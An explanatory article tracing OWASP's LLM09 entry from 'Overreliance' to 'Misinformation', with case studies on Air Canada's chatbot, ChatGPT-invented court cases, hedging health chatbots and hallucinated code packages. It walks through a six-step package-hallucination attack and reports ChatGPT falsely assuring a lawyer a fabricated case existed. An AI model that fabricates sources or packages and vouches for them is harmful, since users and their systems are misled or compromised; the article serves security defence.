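# How OWASP's LLM09 changed from Overreliance (2023) to Misinformation (2025)

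## The 2023 entry: Overreliance

In 2023 the Open Worldwide Application Security Project (OWASP) published its first list of the ten most serious security risks in applications built on large language models. The ninth was "Overreliance", which means trusting a model's output without adequate checking. The 2025 edition, published in November 2024, kept the entry in ninth place but renamed it "Misinformation" and treated overreliance as something that worsens the harm from false output. Misinformation is seventh (LLM07) in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates Top 10 security risks for LLM applications*.

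A large language model (LLM) is trained on large amounts of text to produce text of its own, including program code. ChatGPT is the best-known example. LLMs sometimes produce fabricated statements that look accurate, which is usually called hallucination (OWASP also uses "confabulation"). OWASP's list covers applications that companies build around LLMs, such as a chatbot on a shop's website or an assistant that writes code for programmers. LLM09 is only a rank on that list, so it can refer to a different risk in the next edition.

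### How OWASP made the list

OWASP is a nonprofit foundation whose volunteers write free guidance on software security. Its "Top 10" format dates to 2001, when Jeff Williams, an OWASP founder, listed the worst risks in web applications for developers who mostly had little idea how to build them securely. Steve Wilson, who led the LLM project, describes the newer list's origin in *The OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications*, a chapter of his O'Reilly book on LLM security. In the spring of 2023, he was collecting research papers on the subject and summarizing them with ChatGPT. He gave ChatGPT a few examples from the web list, asked it for a draft Top 10 in the same format, and sent the result to Williams for an opinion without mentioning that ChatGPT had written most of it. The list that grew out of this draft would soon warn against relying on unchecked model output.

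The project then grew very fast. Wilson had expected 10 or 15 interested people, but 260 had signed up by the time he spoke to the security company ReversingLabs that spring. The group had given itself eight weeks to finish a first version. OWASP counted over 370 members at the start of July and nearly 500 "experts" by August, of whom more than 125 contributed actively. Wilson's account in Security Boulevard's *Understanding the OWASP Top 10 for LLMs* (2023) was that just under 500 people had joined the project's main Slack channel, which does not mean that 500 experts weighed each risk.

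Members spent a month proposing vulnerabilities and wrote up 43 distinct threats. Several rounds of voting cut these to ten. A sub-team then worked on each entry, and OWASP opened the texts to public review. The first list therefore reflects what interested practitioners considered most serious within a year of ChatGPT's release, rather than a count of actual incidents. Wilson said at the time that he expected later editions to use more data from real breaches, as other OWASP lists do. OWASP first used such data to rank the risks in 2026.

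OWASP (2023) named developers, data scientists and security experts who design and build LLM applications as its main readers. Paganini (2023), in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM (Large Language Model) applications is out!*, also included managers and whole organizations. Each entry describes the risk, gives common examples, lists preventive measures, presents attack scenarios and links to further reading. This format suits a flaw that an attacker exploits and a developer repairs. Overreliance fits it poorly, because much of the problem lies in how readers judge the output.

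### From the first draft to version 1.0

Trend Micro, a security company, dates the first public draft of the list to May 2023. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* reproduced a first draft with "Overreliance on LLM-generated content" in sixth place. The draft's short explanation was that such reliance can do harm if no human is in the loop. Chris Hughes, a security executive whom ReversingLabs interviewed, called it one of the most pertinent risks in the draft, but conceded that it "isn't necessarily a direct technical vulnerability". He described it as socio-technical, meaning that it arises from people and software together. He also worried that developers who hand their work to LLMs would lose their skills, a concern that the 2023 entry does not include.

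OWASP published a preview, version 0.5, on 1 July 2023. Overreliance was now ninth, where it stayed for the rest of the year. OWASP (2023) called it a security vulnerability that "arises when systems excessively depend on LLMs" for decisions or content without adequate oversight, validation mechanisms or risk communication. OWASP placed the fault with systems, presumably including the organization around the software, since a program alone can hardly be responsible for telling users about risk.

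Five common examples followed:

- factually incorrect information, such as a wrong account of a historical event
- nonsensical output, such as a grammatical poem or story that makes no logical sense
- source conflation, where the model mixes material from different sources into something misleading, for instance historical data with current events
- "overindulgence", an odd name for output that a reader could wrongly take for a leak of confidential information
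- inadequate risk communication, where technology companies do not properly tell end users what can go wrong

Four of these are things a model produces, and the fifth is a failing of the company that supplies it. None of them describes anyone relying on a model. An incoherent story, for example, involves no overreliance until somebody uses it. The first full text therefore already had the mismatch between title and contents that the 2025 edition would resolve by changing the title. In the one-paragraph summary, OWASP also wrote that overreliance "can lead to misinformation", although the model usually gets something wrong before anyone trusts it. A charitable reading is that trust lets the error spread.

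The three scenarios in version 0.5 illustrated reliance better. In one, a corporation publishes a hallucinated claim about a product and confuses its customers. In another, a news organization runs an article in which the LLM has conflated its sources. In the third, a chatbot user acts on harmful content because nobody explained the chatbot's limits. None of the three involves an attacker, although they were listed under the heading "Example Attack Scenarios".

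Version 0.9, the release candidate that followed later in July, moved the entry closer to ordinary security work. OWASP (2023) now wrote of "systems or people" who depend on LLMs without sufficient oversight. The new wording also covered people such as the programmer who pastes in a model's code without reading it. Insecure code replaced "overindulgence" among the examples. Two of the three scenarios now concerned software development, and the news organization scenario now included a malicious actor who feeds the model misleading information. This addition fits a little oddly with the reading list, to which OWASP added a Washington Post article about the news site CNET and the corrections to its AI-written articles. The CNET story was about plain errors and was closer to the version 0.5 scenario.

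Version 1.0, dated 1 August 2023, made few changes and kept the examples and scenarios nearly the same. OWASP (2023) dropped the statement that overreliance is a security vulnerability and wrote that it "occurs when systems or people depend on LLMs" without sufficient oversight. Every version of the description up to this point had opened by describing dependence on LLMs.

### Version 1.1 and the shift to the model's error

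OWASP changed the opening in version 1.1, dated 16 October 2023. The new opening said that overreliance can occur when a model gets something wrong and presents it "in an authoritative manner". The fourth sentence was the first to mention people and systems that trust the information. It also listed "a security breach" first among the possible consequences, a harm that version 1.0 had not named at that point. OWASP therefore shifted the emphasis from the user's dependence to the model's error between 1 August and 16 October 2023, about a year before it changed the title.

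| Version | Date | Where the description begins | Common examples | Attack scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 July 2023 | Systems that depend too much on LLMs | 5 | 3, none with an attacker |
| 0.9 | July 2023 | Systems or people that depend on LLMs | 5 | 3, two with an attacker |
| 1.0 | 1 August 2023 | Systems or people that depend on LLMs | 5 | 3, two with an attacker |
| 1.1 | 16 October 2023 | An LLM that gives wrong information with authority | 2 | 4, two with an attacker |

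The new sentence is a weaker definition than the old one because it ties overreliance to the model's errors. A clerk who never checks the model's answers relies on it too much, even when every answer is right. A colleague who checks each answer does not overrely on the model, however often it is wrong. Overreliance does damage when the model makes an error, but the error is not part of overreliance itself. The cautious "can occur when" may be a sign that OWASP recognized this. Still, the new opening suits the list's audience of developers, who can test a model for errors far more easily than they can test users for credulity.

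OWASP did not carry the change through the document. The one-paragraph summary at the front of version 1.1 is identical to the one in version 0.9. In it, OWASP warns that "systems or people overly depending on LLMs without oversight" risk false information, misunderstandings, legal trouble and security holes. Anyone who read only the summary page, as many readers presumably do, would still have learned that the problem was excessive dependence. The summary also describes the people or systems that depend too much as the ones harmed, which fits a company that deploys a chatbot better than it fits the company's customers.

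OWASP cut the examples from five to two. Both are better than what they replaced because each now includes a bad output and a missing check, which makes it recognizably a case of overreliance. In one, the model states something inaccurate as if it were highly authoritative, the overall system lacks proper checks and balances to deal with this, and the information misleads a user, leading to harm. In the other, the model suggests insecure or faulty code, which goes into a software system without proper oversight or verification. OWASP dropped nonsensical text and source conflation as separate examples. It also dropped inadequate risk communication, but kept the advice to warn users among its eight preventive measures.

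Version 1.1 has four attack scenarios:

1. A news organization relies heavily on an LLM to write articles, and a malicious actor feeds the model misleading information, which spreads disinformation.
2. "The AI" unintentionally plagiarizes content, which leads to copyright trouble and a loss of trust in the organization.
3. A development team uses an LLM to speed up its coding, and the model's suggestions bring in insecure default settings or go against secure coding practice.
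4. An LLM recommends a code library that does not exist, and a developer who trusts the recommendation builds a malicious package into the firm's software.

The plagiarism scenario reads strangely because it used to be the last sentence of the news scenario. OWASP numbered it separately without saying which AI or organization it meant.

Only the news and library scenarios require an attacker. OWASP mentions a malicious actor in the news scenario but not in the library scenario, though the attack there depends on one too. Package hallucination, the model's recommendation of a package that does not exist, is only an error until someone registers malicious code under the invented name. Plagiarism requires no ill will. Insecure code is less clear-cut because an intruder may well exploit the weakness later, but the weakness gets into the application without one. Half of the "attack scenarios"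 are therefore accidents, which a security team would have missed if it looked only for adversaries.

### Where Overreliance stopped and other entries began

Two other entries in the 2023 list cover harm from bad model output. Insecure Output Handling (LLM02) covers output that an application passes to other software without validating or sanitizing it. Excessive Agency (LLM08) covers applications in which the model has functions it does not need, overly broad permissions, or the autonomy to take high-impact steps without approval.

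This example, which is not from OWASP, shows how the three differ. Suppose a company has an assistant that answers questions about its servers. An engineer asks how to free some disk space, and the model replies with a command that would delete a folder of customer records.

- The engineer trusts the answer, copies the command and runs it. This is Overreliance, and the remedy is for her to check the command before using it.
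- The application sends the text of every answer straight to the server's command line, which executes it. This is Insecure Output Handling, and the remedy is to validate the output before any other program receives it.
- The developers have given the assistant a tool for deleting files, although its job is only to report on disk use, and it deletes the folder itself. This is Excessive Agency, and the remedy is an account that can read files and do nothing more.

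The wrong command is the same each time, and the customers lose the same records.

OWASP explained some of these distinctions explicitly. In version 1.1, it added a sentence to LLM02 saying that Insecure Output Handling deals with outputs "before they are passed downstream", while Overreliance covers broader concerns about overdependence on their accuracy and appropriateness. It also distinguished Excessive Agency from Insecure Output Handling, which it tied to insufficient scrutiny of outputs. Excessive Agency can lead to damage regardless of whether the model malfunctioned because of a hallucination, an attacker's hidden instruction or a badly worded request. OWASP left readers to work out how Excessive Agency differed from Overreliance.

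Overreliance is easy to distinguish from Insecure Output Handling when a person trusts the model, but less so when "systems" can overrely too. An application that feeds unchecked answers to a command line is a system that depends on an LLM without oversight, so it fits the summary of LLM09. It also fits the summary of LLM02, where OWASP described the fault as output "accepted without scrutiny". The sentence OWASP added to LLM02 also explained Overreliance as overdependence, although in the same version OWASP rewrote LLM09 to begin with the model's mistake.

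## The 2025 rewrite: Misinformation

OWASP rewrote the list over most of 2024, starting with a survey about version 1.1. Mello reported in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM 2.0* that more than 100 people replied, about three quarters of them new to the project or just becoming active in it. Data privacy stood out among their concerns, but they also asked for more advice on safety and bias. This surprised Wilson, because application security teams had not usually dealt with either. He said "everything is on the table" for the next version, including which vulnerabilities to list and how to classify them.

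### From 34 candidates to ten

In its May newsletter, OWASP (2024) called for new entries to the list. Krishna Sankar, the newsletter's editor, wanted it to cover users' safety and their trust in LLM applications, as well as operators' security. By July he was describing this as the general focus of the new version.

In June OWASP (2024) published 34 candidates and asked members to vote on them between 16 and 30 June. No candidate had the title "Misinformation". One was called "Dangerous Hallucinations" and covered plausible but false information that a model confidently presents as accurate. Another was a proposal to rewrite LLM09, which made three points:

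- Overreliance does not cause hallucination, and hallucination does not cause overreliance.
- Hallucination should have its own place on the list, outside LLM09.
- LLM09 should add the risks that arise when a company's staff get at its knowledge through AI, such as a loss of agency, uneven data and opaque systems.

The proposal quoted outdated text as current. It objected to a sentence in which overreliance leads to misinformation "due to 'hallucinations'", but that sentence came from version 0.5, and OWASP had replaced it before the end of July 2023. The objection still applied to version 1.1, perhaps even more strongly. In that version, OWASP wrote that overreliance can occur when a model gets something wrong, which comes close to treating the error as a cause of the trust.

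OWASP (2024) announced the results in July, mostly as trends. Agents, meaning LLM systems that act with some autonomy, had become more important to voters. Prompt injection, in which crafted input changes what a model does, had very high priority. The newsletter's text gave no scores for Overreliance or Dangerous Hallucinations, and the detailed figures were in slides and files on GitHub.

The project then planned to merge and narrow the candidates by 1 August and publish on 1 October, but it fell about four weeks behind. In September it had 13 entries left, and it took comments on them until 4 October (OWASP, 2024). It then asked members to pick ten of the 12 remaining candidates by 15 October (OWASP, 2024). The highlights it sent with this second ballot covered supply chains, retrieval systems and more complex attacks, but did not mention LLM09 under either name. A release candidate was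 out by the project meeting of 6 November, and members were sending feedback on errors and formatting (OWASP, *Episode 24*, 2024). The final document is dated 18 November.

### Why the name changed

OWASP gave no reason for the new name when it released the list. In its press release, OWASP (2024) picked out four specific changes:

- Denial of Service had grown into Unbounded Consumption, which also covers unexpected costs.
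- There was a new entry on vectors and embeddings, the numerical representations that retrieval systems use to find text.
- There was another new entry on leaks of the system prompt, a developer's standing instructions to the model.
- Excessive Agency had expanded.

OWASP (2024) named the same four in its opening letter. Wilson signed the letter with Ads Dawson, who led the vulnerability entries as a whole, and they did not say who had been responsible for LLM09. Wilson also explained several changes to a reporter for Infosecurity Magazine's *OWASP Warns of Growing Data Exposure Risk from AI*, where Misinformation appears only in the full list.

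Two contributors, Sandy Dunn and Rock Lambros, discussed the new edition in early 2025 on ITSPmagazine's podcast *The 2025 OWASP Top 10 for LLMs*. Dunn described the merged, new and reordered entries and mentioned Misinformation only for its position near the bottom. Lambros, who had joined towards the end of the revision, thought the original list was about technical risks to models, while Misinformation reflected how much people had come to depend on LLMs for communication and decisions. This is one contributor's retrospective interpretation, and it is slightly odd, since growing dependence sounds like a reason to keep the title "Overreliance".

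The most likely explanation is that OWASP merged Dangerous Hallucinations with the old LLM09. This is an inference, but the schedule included a merging step, and the 2025 definition closely resembles the description of Dangerous Hallucinations on the June ballot. The reading list of OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* also contains a trace of the rewrite proposal. Its last link goes to a Microsoft paper on "AI-mediated enterprise knowledge", the subject the proposal would have added, although OWASP does not discuss that subject in the entry.

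If this is right, the proposal succeeded only in part. The proposal was to move hallucination out of LLM09, but OWASP put false output at the center of LLM09 and kept overreliance there in a smaller role. Wilson probably saw little difficulty in combining the two. OWASP (2024) quoted him in the November newsletter as saying that overlap between concepts had never bothered him, because the document was meant to get people thinking about risks. He also said that the description was the most important thing to get right, since readers have to understand why they should worry.

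None of this explains why OWASP chose "Misinformation" over "Hallucination". A plausible reason is that the new text attributes false output to other causes besides hallucination. The drawback is that many people associate misinformation with false stories on social media. On the June ballot, one candidate used the word for something that malicious actors spread, alongside deepfakes and cyber warfare, but LLM09 applies it to false output regardless of intent.

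### The two texts side by side

| Part of the entry | Version 1.1 (October 2023) | 2025 edition (November 2024) |
|---|---|---|
| What the risk is | Overreliance, which can occur when a model gives wrong information with authority | Misinformation: false or misleading output that appears credible |
| Causes of bad output | Hallucination, used for all incorrect, inappropriate or unsafe content | Hallucination, biases from training data, incomplete information |
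| Place of overreliance | The title of the entry | A "related issue" that makes the impact worse |
| Who can overrely | People or systems | Users |
| Common examples | 2, both with a missing check | 4, one with a missing check |
| Attack scenarios | 4: news articles, plagiarism, insecure code, invented package | 2: invented package, medical chatbot |
| Preventive measures | 8 | 8, of which 6 continue earlier ones |

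The biggest change is that misinformation now comes before overreliance. In version 1.1, OWASP listed misinformation as one possible result of people or systems trusting a model's errors. In the 2025 edition, misinformation exists before anyone reads it, and overreliance then "exacerbates the impact" because users may build the false information into important decisions.

The 2025 definition still depends partly on the reader. Version 1.1 required an authoritative manner, which depends on how the model phrases its answer, but whether an answer "appears credible" also depends on who reads it. A patient may believe a dose that a pharmacist would immediately recognize as absurd. A developer testing for misinformation in OWASP's sense therefore needs to know something about the application's users as well as the correct answers.

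OWASP also says more about where false output comes from, describing hallucination as the model filling gaps in its training data with statistical patterns, without truly understanding the content. A model learns from its training text which words tend to follow which others. If someone asks for the opening hours of a small museum that the text hardly mentions, the model can still produce hours that look normal but are wrong, because it has learned the form of such answers much better than this particular fact.

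The other two causes are training-data bias and incomplete information. OWASP does not explain how either works, but both can mislead people without the model inventing anything. A model trained mostly on one side of a dispute may give a one-sided account in which each statement is true. A shop's chatbot that has last year's price list may accurately quote prices that are out of date. Incomplete information is hard to separate from OWASP's account of hallucination, which also starts from a gap in what the model has learned. A developer would still want to separate them, because a new price list would fix the chatbot but would not stop a model from making up prices.

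Overreliance is no longer the entry's title, but it is better defined. OWASP now describes it as users putting "excessive trust in LLM-generated content" without checking whether it is right. This definition depends on what users do, even if the model has made no mistake, whereas the opening of version 1.1 required a mistake. The new wording also leaves out systems, so an application that passes unchecked output to other software no longer counts as overrelying. This reduces the 2023 overlap with Insecure Output Handling, now called Improper Output Handling.

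The new title also narrows the entry. Version 1.1 covered content that was "inappropriate or unsafe" as well as incorrect, and one of its scenarios was plagiarism. A company that publishes a plagiarized but accurate paragraph without checking it has relied on the model too much, but it has not spread misinformation. OWASP removed the plagiarism scenario and the wording about inappropriate and unsafe content, so after November 2024 LLM09 covered slightly fewer of the problems that unreviewed output can cause.

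### A wrong answer that nobody believes

An example, not from OWASP, shows how the two definitions apply. An employee asks her company's HR assistant how much notice she must give before leaving. The assistant replies, without hedging, that it is 30 days. She checks the staff handbook, sees that it is 14, and ignores the assistant's answer.

Version 1.1 is ambiguous about this case. The model stated an error with authority, which meets the condition in the opening sentence, but OWASP wrote only that overreliance "can" occur under that condition. The employee did not trust the answer and checked it herself, so neither of the two common examples fits, because both involve a missing check. A security team would reasonably conclude there was no overreliance and close the matter.

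Under the 2025 definition, the assistant's answer of thirty days was misinformation as soon as it was given, because it was wrong and believable. Her check of the handbook did not change that, but it prevented overreliance and therefore the harm. If the assistant had said 3,000 days, hardly anyone would have believed it, and the answer would arguably not have been misinformation.

The 2025 text is more useful to the company here because it directs the security team to a defect that needs fixing even though it has harmed nobody. The assistant apparently does not use the handbook, and the next employee may not check it either. A team that considers only overreliance could count the same event as a success because this employee did check.

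Suppose the assistant correctly says 14 days and the employee resigns based on that answer alone. By the 2025 description, she has trusted the assistant too much, but there is no misinformation for her trust to make worse. The opening of version 1.1 does not cover her case either, and only the versions up to 1.0 clearly did. The two later definitions therefore give little help to a company that wants to find careless habits before an answer turns out wrong.

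### Examples and scenarios

The four common examples in the 2025 edition are factual inaccuracies, unsupported claims, misrepresentation of expertise and unsafe code generation. OWASP attached a real incident or research to each, whereas the two examples in version 1.1 were generic. All four descriptions begin with what the model does. Both version 1.1 examples mentioned a failure to verify, but in the 2025 edition only the one on code does.

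OWASP kept one of the four earlier attack scenarios and added its missing steps. Version 1.1 did not explain how a model's recommendation of a nonexistent package led a developer to install a malicious one. In the 2025 version, attackers test popular coding assistants to learn which nonexistent package names the assistants often suggest, then publish malicious packages under those names in widely used repositories. Developers who follow the suggestions install the attackers' code, which can give the attackers access to the developers' systems.

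In the other scenario, which is new, a company offers a chatbot for medical diagnosis without making sure it is accurate enough, patients are harmed, and the company loses a lawsuit. OWASP says twice in the same paragraph that this requires no attacker, presumably because security readers would otherwise wonder why the scenario was included. It attributes the failure to "insufficient oversight and reliability of the LLM system" and does not blame the patients for believing the chatbot. This is probably the clearest sign of a change in emphasis. Patients who ask the chatbot for a diagnosis are using it as intended, and most of them have no good way to check the answer.

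The 2025 scenarios no longer include the news organization, although the Washington Post article about CNET is still on the reading list. The rewrite also dropped the scenario about insecure default settings. The example on unsafe code partly covers the same subject, but it discusses bad or nonexistent libraries and doesn't mention settings.

### What OWASP told developers to do

Both versions list eight preventive measures, and six of the 2025 measures continue ones from 2023. The table groups the measures by what they mainly act on. The grouping is not OWASP's, and some of the choices are debatable.

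| 2025 measure | In version 1.1? | Acts mainly on |
|---|---|---|
| Retrieval-augmented generation | No | Application |
| Model fine-tuning | Yes | Model |
| Cross-verification and human oversight | Yes, but without trained reviewers | User |
| Automatic validation | Yes | Application |
| Risk communication | Yes | User |
| Secure coding practices | Yes | User (a developer who uses the model's code) |
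| User interface design | Yes | Application |
| Training and education | No | User |

The most prominent addition is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which OWASP put first. The application searches a trusted source for relevant passages and gives them to the model with the question. In the HR example, it would find the handbook's section on notice periods, and the model could answer from that instead of from its general knowledge of them. RAG counts as an application measure here because it doesn't change the model. The measure that changes the model is fine-tuning, which means further training on selected examples. OWASP also lists chain-of-thought prompting under fine-tuning, but there the developer asks the model to work through a problem in steps, which changes only the request.

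The 2025 version dropped two measures. One was to monitor the output regularly and compare several responses to the same prompt, discarding those that disagree with the rest. This helps with errors that vary between attempts. If nine responses give 14 days and one gives 30, discarding the one removes the error. It does not help when the model makes the same mistake every time, and the attackers in the package scenario look for names that models invent often. OWASP did not give this as its reason for dropping the measure, which would still have been useful against less regular errors.

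The other was to break complex tasks into smaller ones and assign them to different agents. OWASP had argued that this reduces hallucination because each agent "can be held accountable for a smaller task", but accountability is an odd idea to apply to software. The advice would also have been awkward in an edition that expanded Excessive Agency because of the growing use of agents, though the connection is again a guess.

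By this count, the 2025 edition has one measure that acts on the model, three that act on the application and four that act on the user. Version 1.1 has one for the model, four for the application and three for the user. A difference of one measure is too small to conclude much from, but it is a shift toward the user, while OWASP's definition of the risk moved away from the user's trust and toward the model's output. Interface design could reasonably count as a user measure, since labels and warnings work only if people read them, but that would raise both user counts by one and leave the difference the same.

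The cross-checking measure changed in the same direction. In version 1.1, OWASP told its readers to "cross-check the LLM output with trusted external sources", which a developer could take as an instruction to build the check into the application. In the 2025 version, OWASP tells them to encourage users to do the cross-checking. It adds human oversight and fact-checking, especially for critical or sensitive information, so the company still does some of the work. But users who have to verify each answer against another source may see little reason to use the assistant.

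User education is the other wholly new measure. OWASP recommends teaching people about the limits of LLMs, independent verification and critical thinking, and offering specialized training where they need it to judge answers in their own field. It also recommends training human reviewers "to avoid overreliance on AI-generated content". Version 1.1 called for oversight but didn't address the possibility that reviewers might trust the model too. A reviewer who approves 200 fluent answers in a morning can easily stop reading them properly, and the company may not realize that its safeguard no longer works.

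## The four kinds of misinformation, checked against their cases

OWASP summarizes the cases behind its four kinds of misinformation in one sentence each, but only the summary about invented court cases fully matches its source.

### Factual inaccuracies: Air Canada's chatbot

OWASP uses "factual inaccuracies" to mean incorrect statements that lead users to base decisions on false information. It gives the example of Air Canada's chatbot, which it says misinformed travelers, "leading to operational disruptions and legal complications", and caused the airline to lose a lawsuit.

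The lawsuit was a small claim over one passenger's refund. Jake Moffatt's grandmother died on 11 November 2022, and Moffatt went to Air Canada's website the same day to book a flight from Vancouver to Toronto. Moffatt asked the website's chatbot about the airline's reduced fares for bereaved passengers. *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (Rivers, 2024), the decision of British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, quotes a screenshot in which the chatbot said that customers who had already traveled could claim the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue. This was wrong, and the reply linked to a page on which Air Canada ruled out claims after travel.

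Moffatt paid full fare both ways, applied for the refund within a week and did not get it. Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. Rivers called this "a remarkable submission" and held the airline responsible for everything on its website. He awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, or $812.02 with interest and fees. (The two fares he lists add up to $10 more than the total he used, so Moffatt seems to have received $10 too little.)

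The legal complications were real but small, and Rivers mentions no operational disruption or other misinformed traveler. The nearest thing to either is an email in which an Air Canada representative admitted the chatbot had used "misleading words" and said the airline had noted the problem so that it could update the chatbot.

It is also unclear whether the chatbot was an LLM. Air Canada gave the tribunal no information about how it worked, and Moffatt used it 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT. Many customer service chatbots at the time gave answers that staff had written in advance. If this was one of them, the case is not an example of LLM misinformation. The ruling is still relevant to companies that use LLMs, because Rivers held that it makes no difference whether false information comes from a static page or a chatbot.

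The decision doesn't fit neatly with OWASP's account of overreliance. Moffatt trusted the answer over the linked page, which looks like the failure to verify that OWASP describes. But Rivers found that trust reasonable, as he had to for the claim to succeed, because negligent misrepresentation requires that the customer reasonably relied on the statement and suffered a loss as a result. He saw no reason for customers to have to check one part of a company's website against another. A small claims decision carries little weight elsewhere, but a company that plans to rely on OWASP's advice to encourage cross-checking should probably read this one first.

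### Unsupported claims: the invented court cases

OWASP's second kind of misinformation is baseless assertions, which it considers especially harmful in settings such as healthcare and legal proceedings. In its example, ChatGPT fabricated legal cases, "leading to significant issues in court".

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca after a metal serving cart hit his knee on a flight. Avianca replied that he had sued too late. Mata's lawyer, Steven Schwartz, wanted precedents to argue that a bankruptcy had paused the time limit. His firm's research service gave him only limited access to federal cases, so he turned to ChatGPT, which he assumed was "like a super search engine". When he asked for cases, the chatbot "complied by making them up", federal judge Castel wrote in *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023).

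Two lawyers failed to check the result. Schwartz trusted ChatGPT. Peter LoDuca signed the brief because Schwartz could not practice in that court. He read it for style and grammar but did not read any of the cases, because he trusted Schwartz, a colleague of more than 25 years. OWASP's definition of overreliance covers Schwartz but arguably not LoDuca, who relied on a person.

Avianca's lawyers told the court they could not find the cases. The court ordered copies, and the plaintiff's two lawyers filed excerpts that ChatGPT had written. Six of the decisions did not exist. Schwartz had looked for one of them without finding it. He also asked ChatGPT whether it was real, and ChatGPT replied that it "does indeed exist". He gave conflicting accounts of why he asked, but whatever the reason, he still needed the decision itself to confirm that the case was real.

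Castel imposed a $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm, and ordered them to write to Mata and to the judges named on the fake opinions. He saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. He penalized them for acting in bad faith, and wrote that the record would look "quite different" if they had admitted the problem soon after Avianca raised it.

OWASP's summary is therefore vague but fair. The case also shows a harm that does not depend on anyone believing the output, since Avianca's lawyers and the judge had to spend time exposing the fake cases even though they never accepted them. It is less clear why inventing cases is a separate kind of misinformation, because saying that a nonexistent case exists is also a factual inaccuracy.

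Such cases have become common. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at HEC Paris, keeps a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It contained an estimated 712 decisions in December 2025, about 90% of them from that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). Charlotin had counted 1,398 by early May 2026. The software vendor Vaquill reported 2,184 on 10 October, 1,492 of them in the United States. Some of the growth may come from judges checking more closely, and the database omits inventions that nobody noticed.

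Most of the decisions involve people representing themselves, according to *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026). But Charlotin also lists a Georgia case in which a prosecutor and a judge used AI, and a Québec case in which a court annulled an arbitrator's award because it relied on nonexistent authorities. In these two cases, people whose job was to assess the false material failed to catch it.

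Specialized legal tools do not remove the problem, though many use retrieval (RAG), the first remedy on OWASP's list. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Magesh and colleagues in which leading tools of this type hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time. Charlotin's entries for 28 April 2026 include one lawyer who used CoCounsel and another who used Lexis+ Protégé, both products for legal professionals. The lawyer who used Lexis+ Protégé filed three fabricated cases and had to pay $2,500. The entries do not explain how the tools produced the errors, and some may be based on the lawyers' own accounts.

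### Misrepresentation of expertise: the health chatbots

In the third kind, a model seems to understand a complex topic and so misleads users about its expertise. In OWASP's example, chatbots suggested uncertainty about health questions where there was none, "which misled users into believing that unsupported treatments were still under debate".

The source is a newsletter from KFF, an American health policy organization. In *AI Chatbots as Health Information Sources*, Washington and Yilma described a small test that Yilma carried out. In November 2023, and again in March and August 2024, she asked ChatGPT, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot whether each of 11 false claims from KFF's polling on health misinformation was true or false.

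The chatbots mostly pointed out that the claims were false. ChatGPT was the most cautious in the first round. It said there was still some debate about whether ivermectin is an effective treatment for COVID-19 and suggested more research. By 2024 it labeled more of the claims false, but it still hedged on two about firearms. Copilot hedged on the same two in March 2024.

This supports only the first half of OWASP's sentence, because the test did not measure what any user believed. Its only user was Yilma, who already knew the claims were false. She and Washington warned that the observations "are not generalizable scientific research". The model wrongly expressed doubt, but nobody is known to have relied on that error or been harmed by it. In a KFF poll described in the same newsletter, only 29% of adults said they trusted chatbots to provide reliable health information. People may still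 act on advice they say they distrust, so the poll does not settle whether users are misled.

The example also fits its category poorly. A chatbot that says a question is still open claims less knowledge than it could, so it hardly creates an illusion of expertise. Washington and Yilma had a better example in Gemini, which cited specific studies but sometimes got their details wrong. The ivermectin answer is a useful warning to developers against relying on caution to prevent misinformation. The 2023 entry warned about errors that a model presents with authority, but a model can also mislead people by hedging about something well established.

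There is now better evidence that chatbots give poor health answers. HealthDay's *Chatbots Do Not Perform Well for Misinformation-Prone Health Topics* (2026) reported on an audit by Tiller and colleagues, who in February 2025 asked five chatbots about cancer, vaccines, stem cells, nutrition and athletic performance. Two experts rated 49.6% of the answers problematic, including 19.6% highly problematic. The researchers chose these topics because they are prone to misinformation, so the rate for ordinary health questions could be much lower. This audit too assessed the answers, not their effect on patients.

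### Unsafe code generation: packages that do not exist

OWASP's fourth kind covers insecure and nonexistent code libraries. The example sentence mentions only "insecure third-party libraries", which are real but flawed, yet it cites a post by the company Lasso Security about nonexistent ones.

Programmers download ready-made code in packages. Most Python packages come from a public registry called PyPI, and most JavaScript packages from one called npm. A single command containing the package's name downloads and installs it. Churilov (2026), in *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains*, divides an attack on this system into six steps:

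1. The attacker asks a model many programming questions and notes which package names in its answers do not exist.
2. The attacker registers a malicious package under one of those names.
3. A developer later asks the same model, or a related one, for code.
4. The model produces code that refers to the invented name.
5. The developer's installation software downloads the attacker's package.
6. The malicious code runs on the developer's computer.

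The installation would fail before the second step but succeeds after it, although the model's answer is the same. Churilov points out that anyone with an email address can register a package and that neither registry reviews first-time uploads. He put the cost of searching for names on the scale of his study at about $1,160.

In *Diving Deeper into AI Package Hallucinations*, the post that OWASP cites, Lanyado tested both halves of the attack in early 2024. He asked four models 47,803 "how to" questions covering five programming languages. The hallucination rates were 22.2% for GPT-3.5, 24.2% for GPT-4, 29.1% for Cohere's model and 64.5% for Gemini. Attackers could not have used all of the invented package names. Many of the .NET names, for example, began with prefixes reserved for companies such as Microsoft.

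Lanyado then registered one invented name, "huggingface-cli", and uploaded an empty package. He reported more than 30,000 downloads in three months, after using a second dummy package to estimate how many came from automated scanners. He also found the installation command in the instructions for an Alibaba research project. A malicious package could have done considerable harm.

The downloads are weaker evidence about LLMs than they seem. *Hallucination Creates Security Holes*, a DeepLearning.AI article, notes that a tool called huggingface-cli exists but that the command in the models' code was wrong. A developer could have guessed the wrong command or copied it from instructions like Alibaba's. The experiment shows that many people will install a package with a plausible name, but not how many got the name from a model.

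### How often models invent packages

Spracklen, Wijewickrama and colleagues (2024) report the largest academic measurement of invented packages in *We Have a Package for You!*. They generated 576,000 samples of Python and JavaScript code with 16 models and extracted 2.23 million package recommendations, of which 19.7% were invented. The average rate was 5.2% for commercial models and 21.7% for open-source ones.

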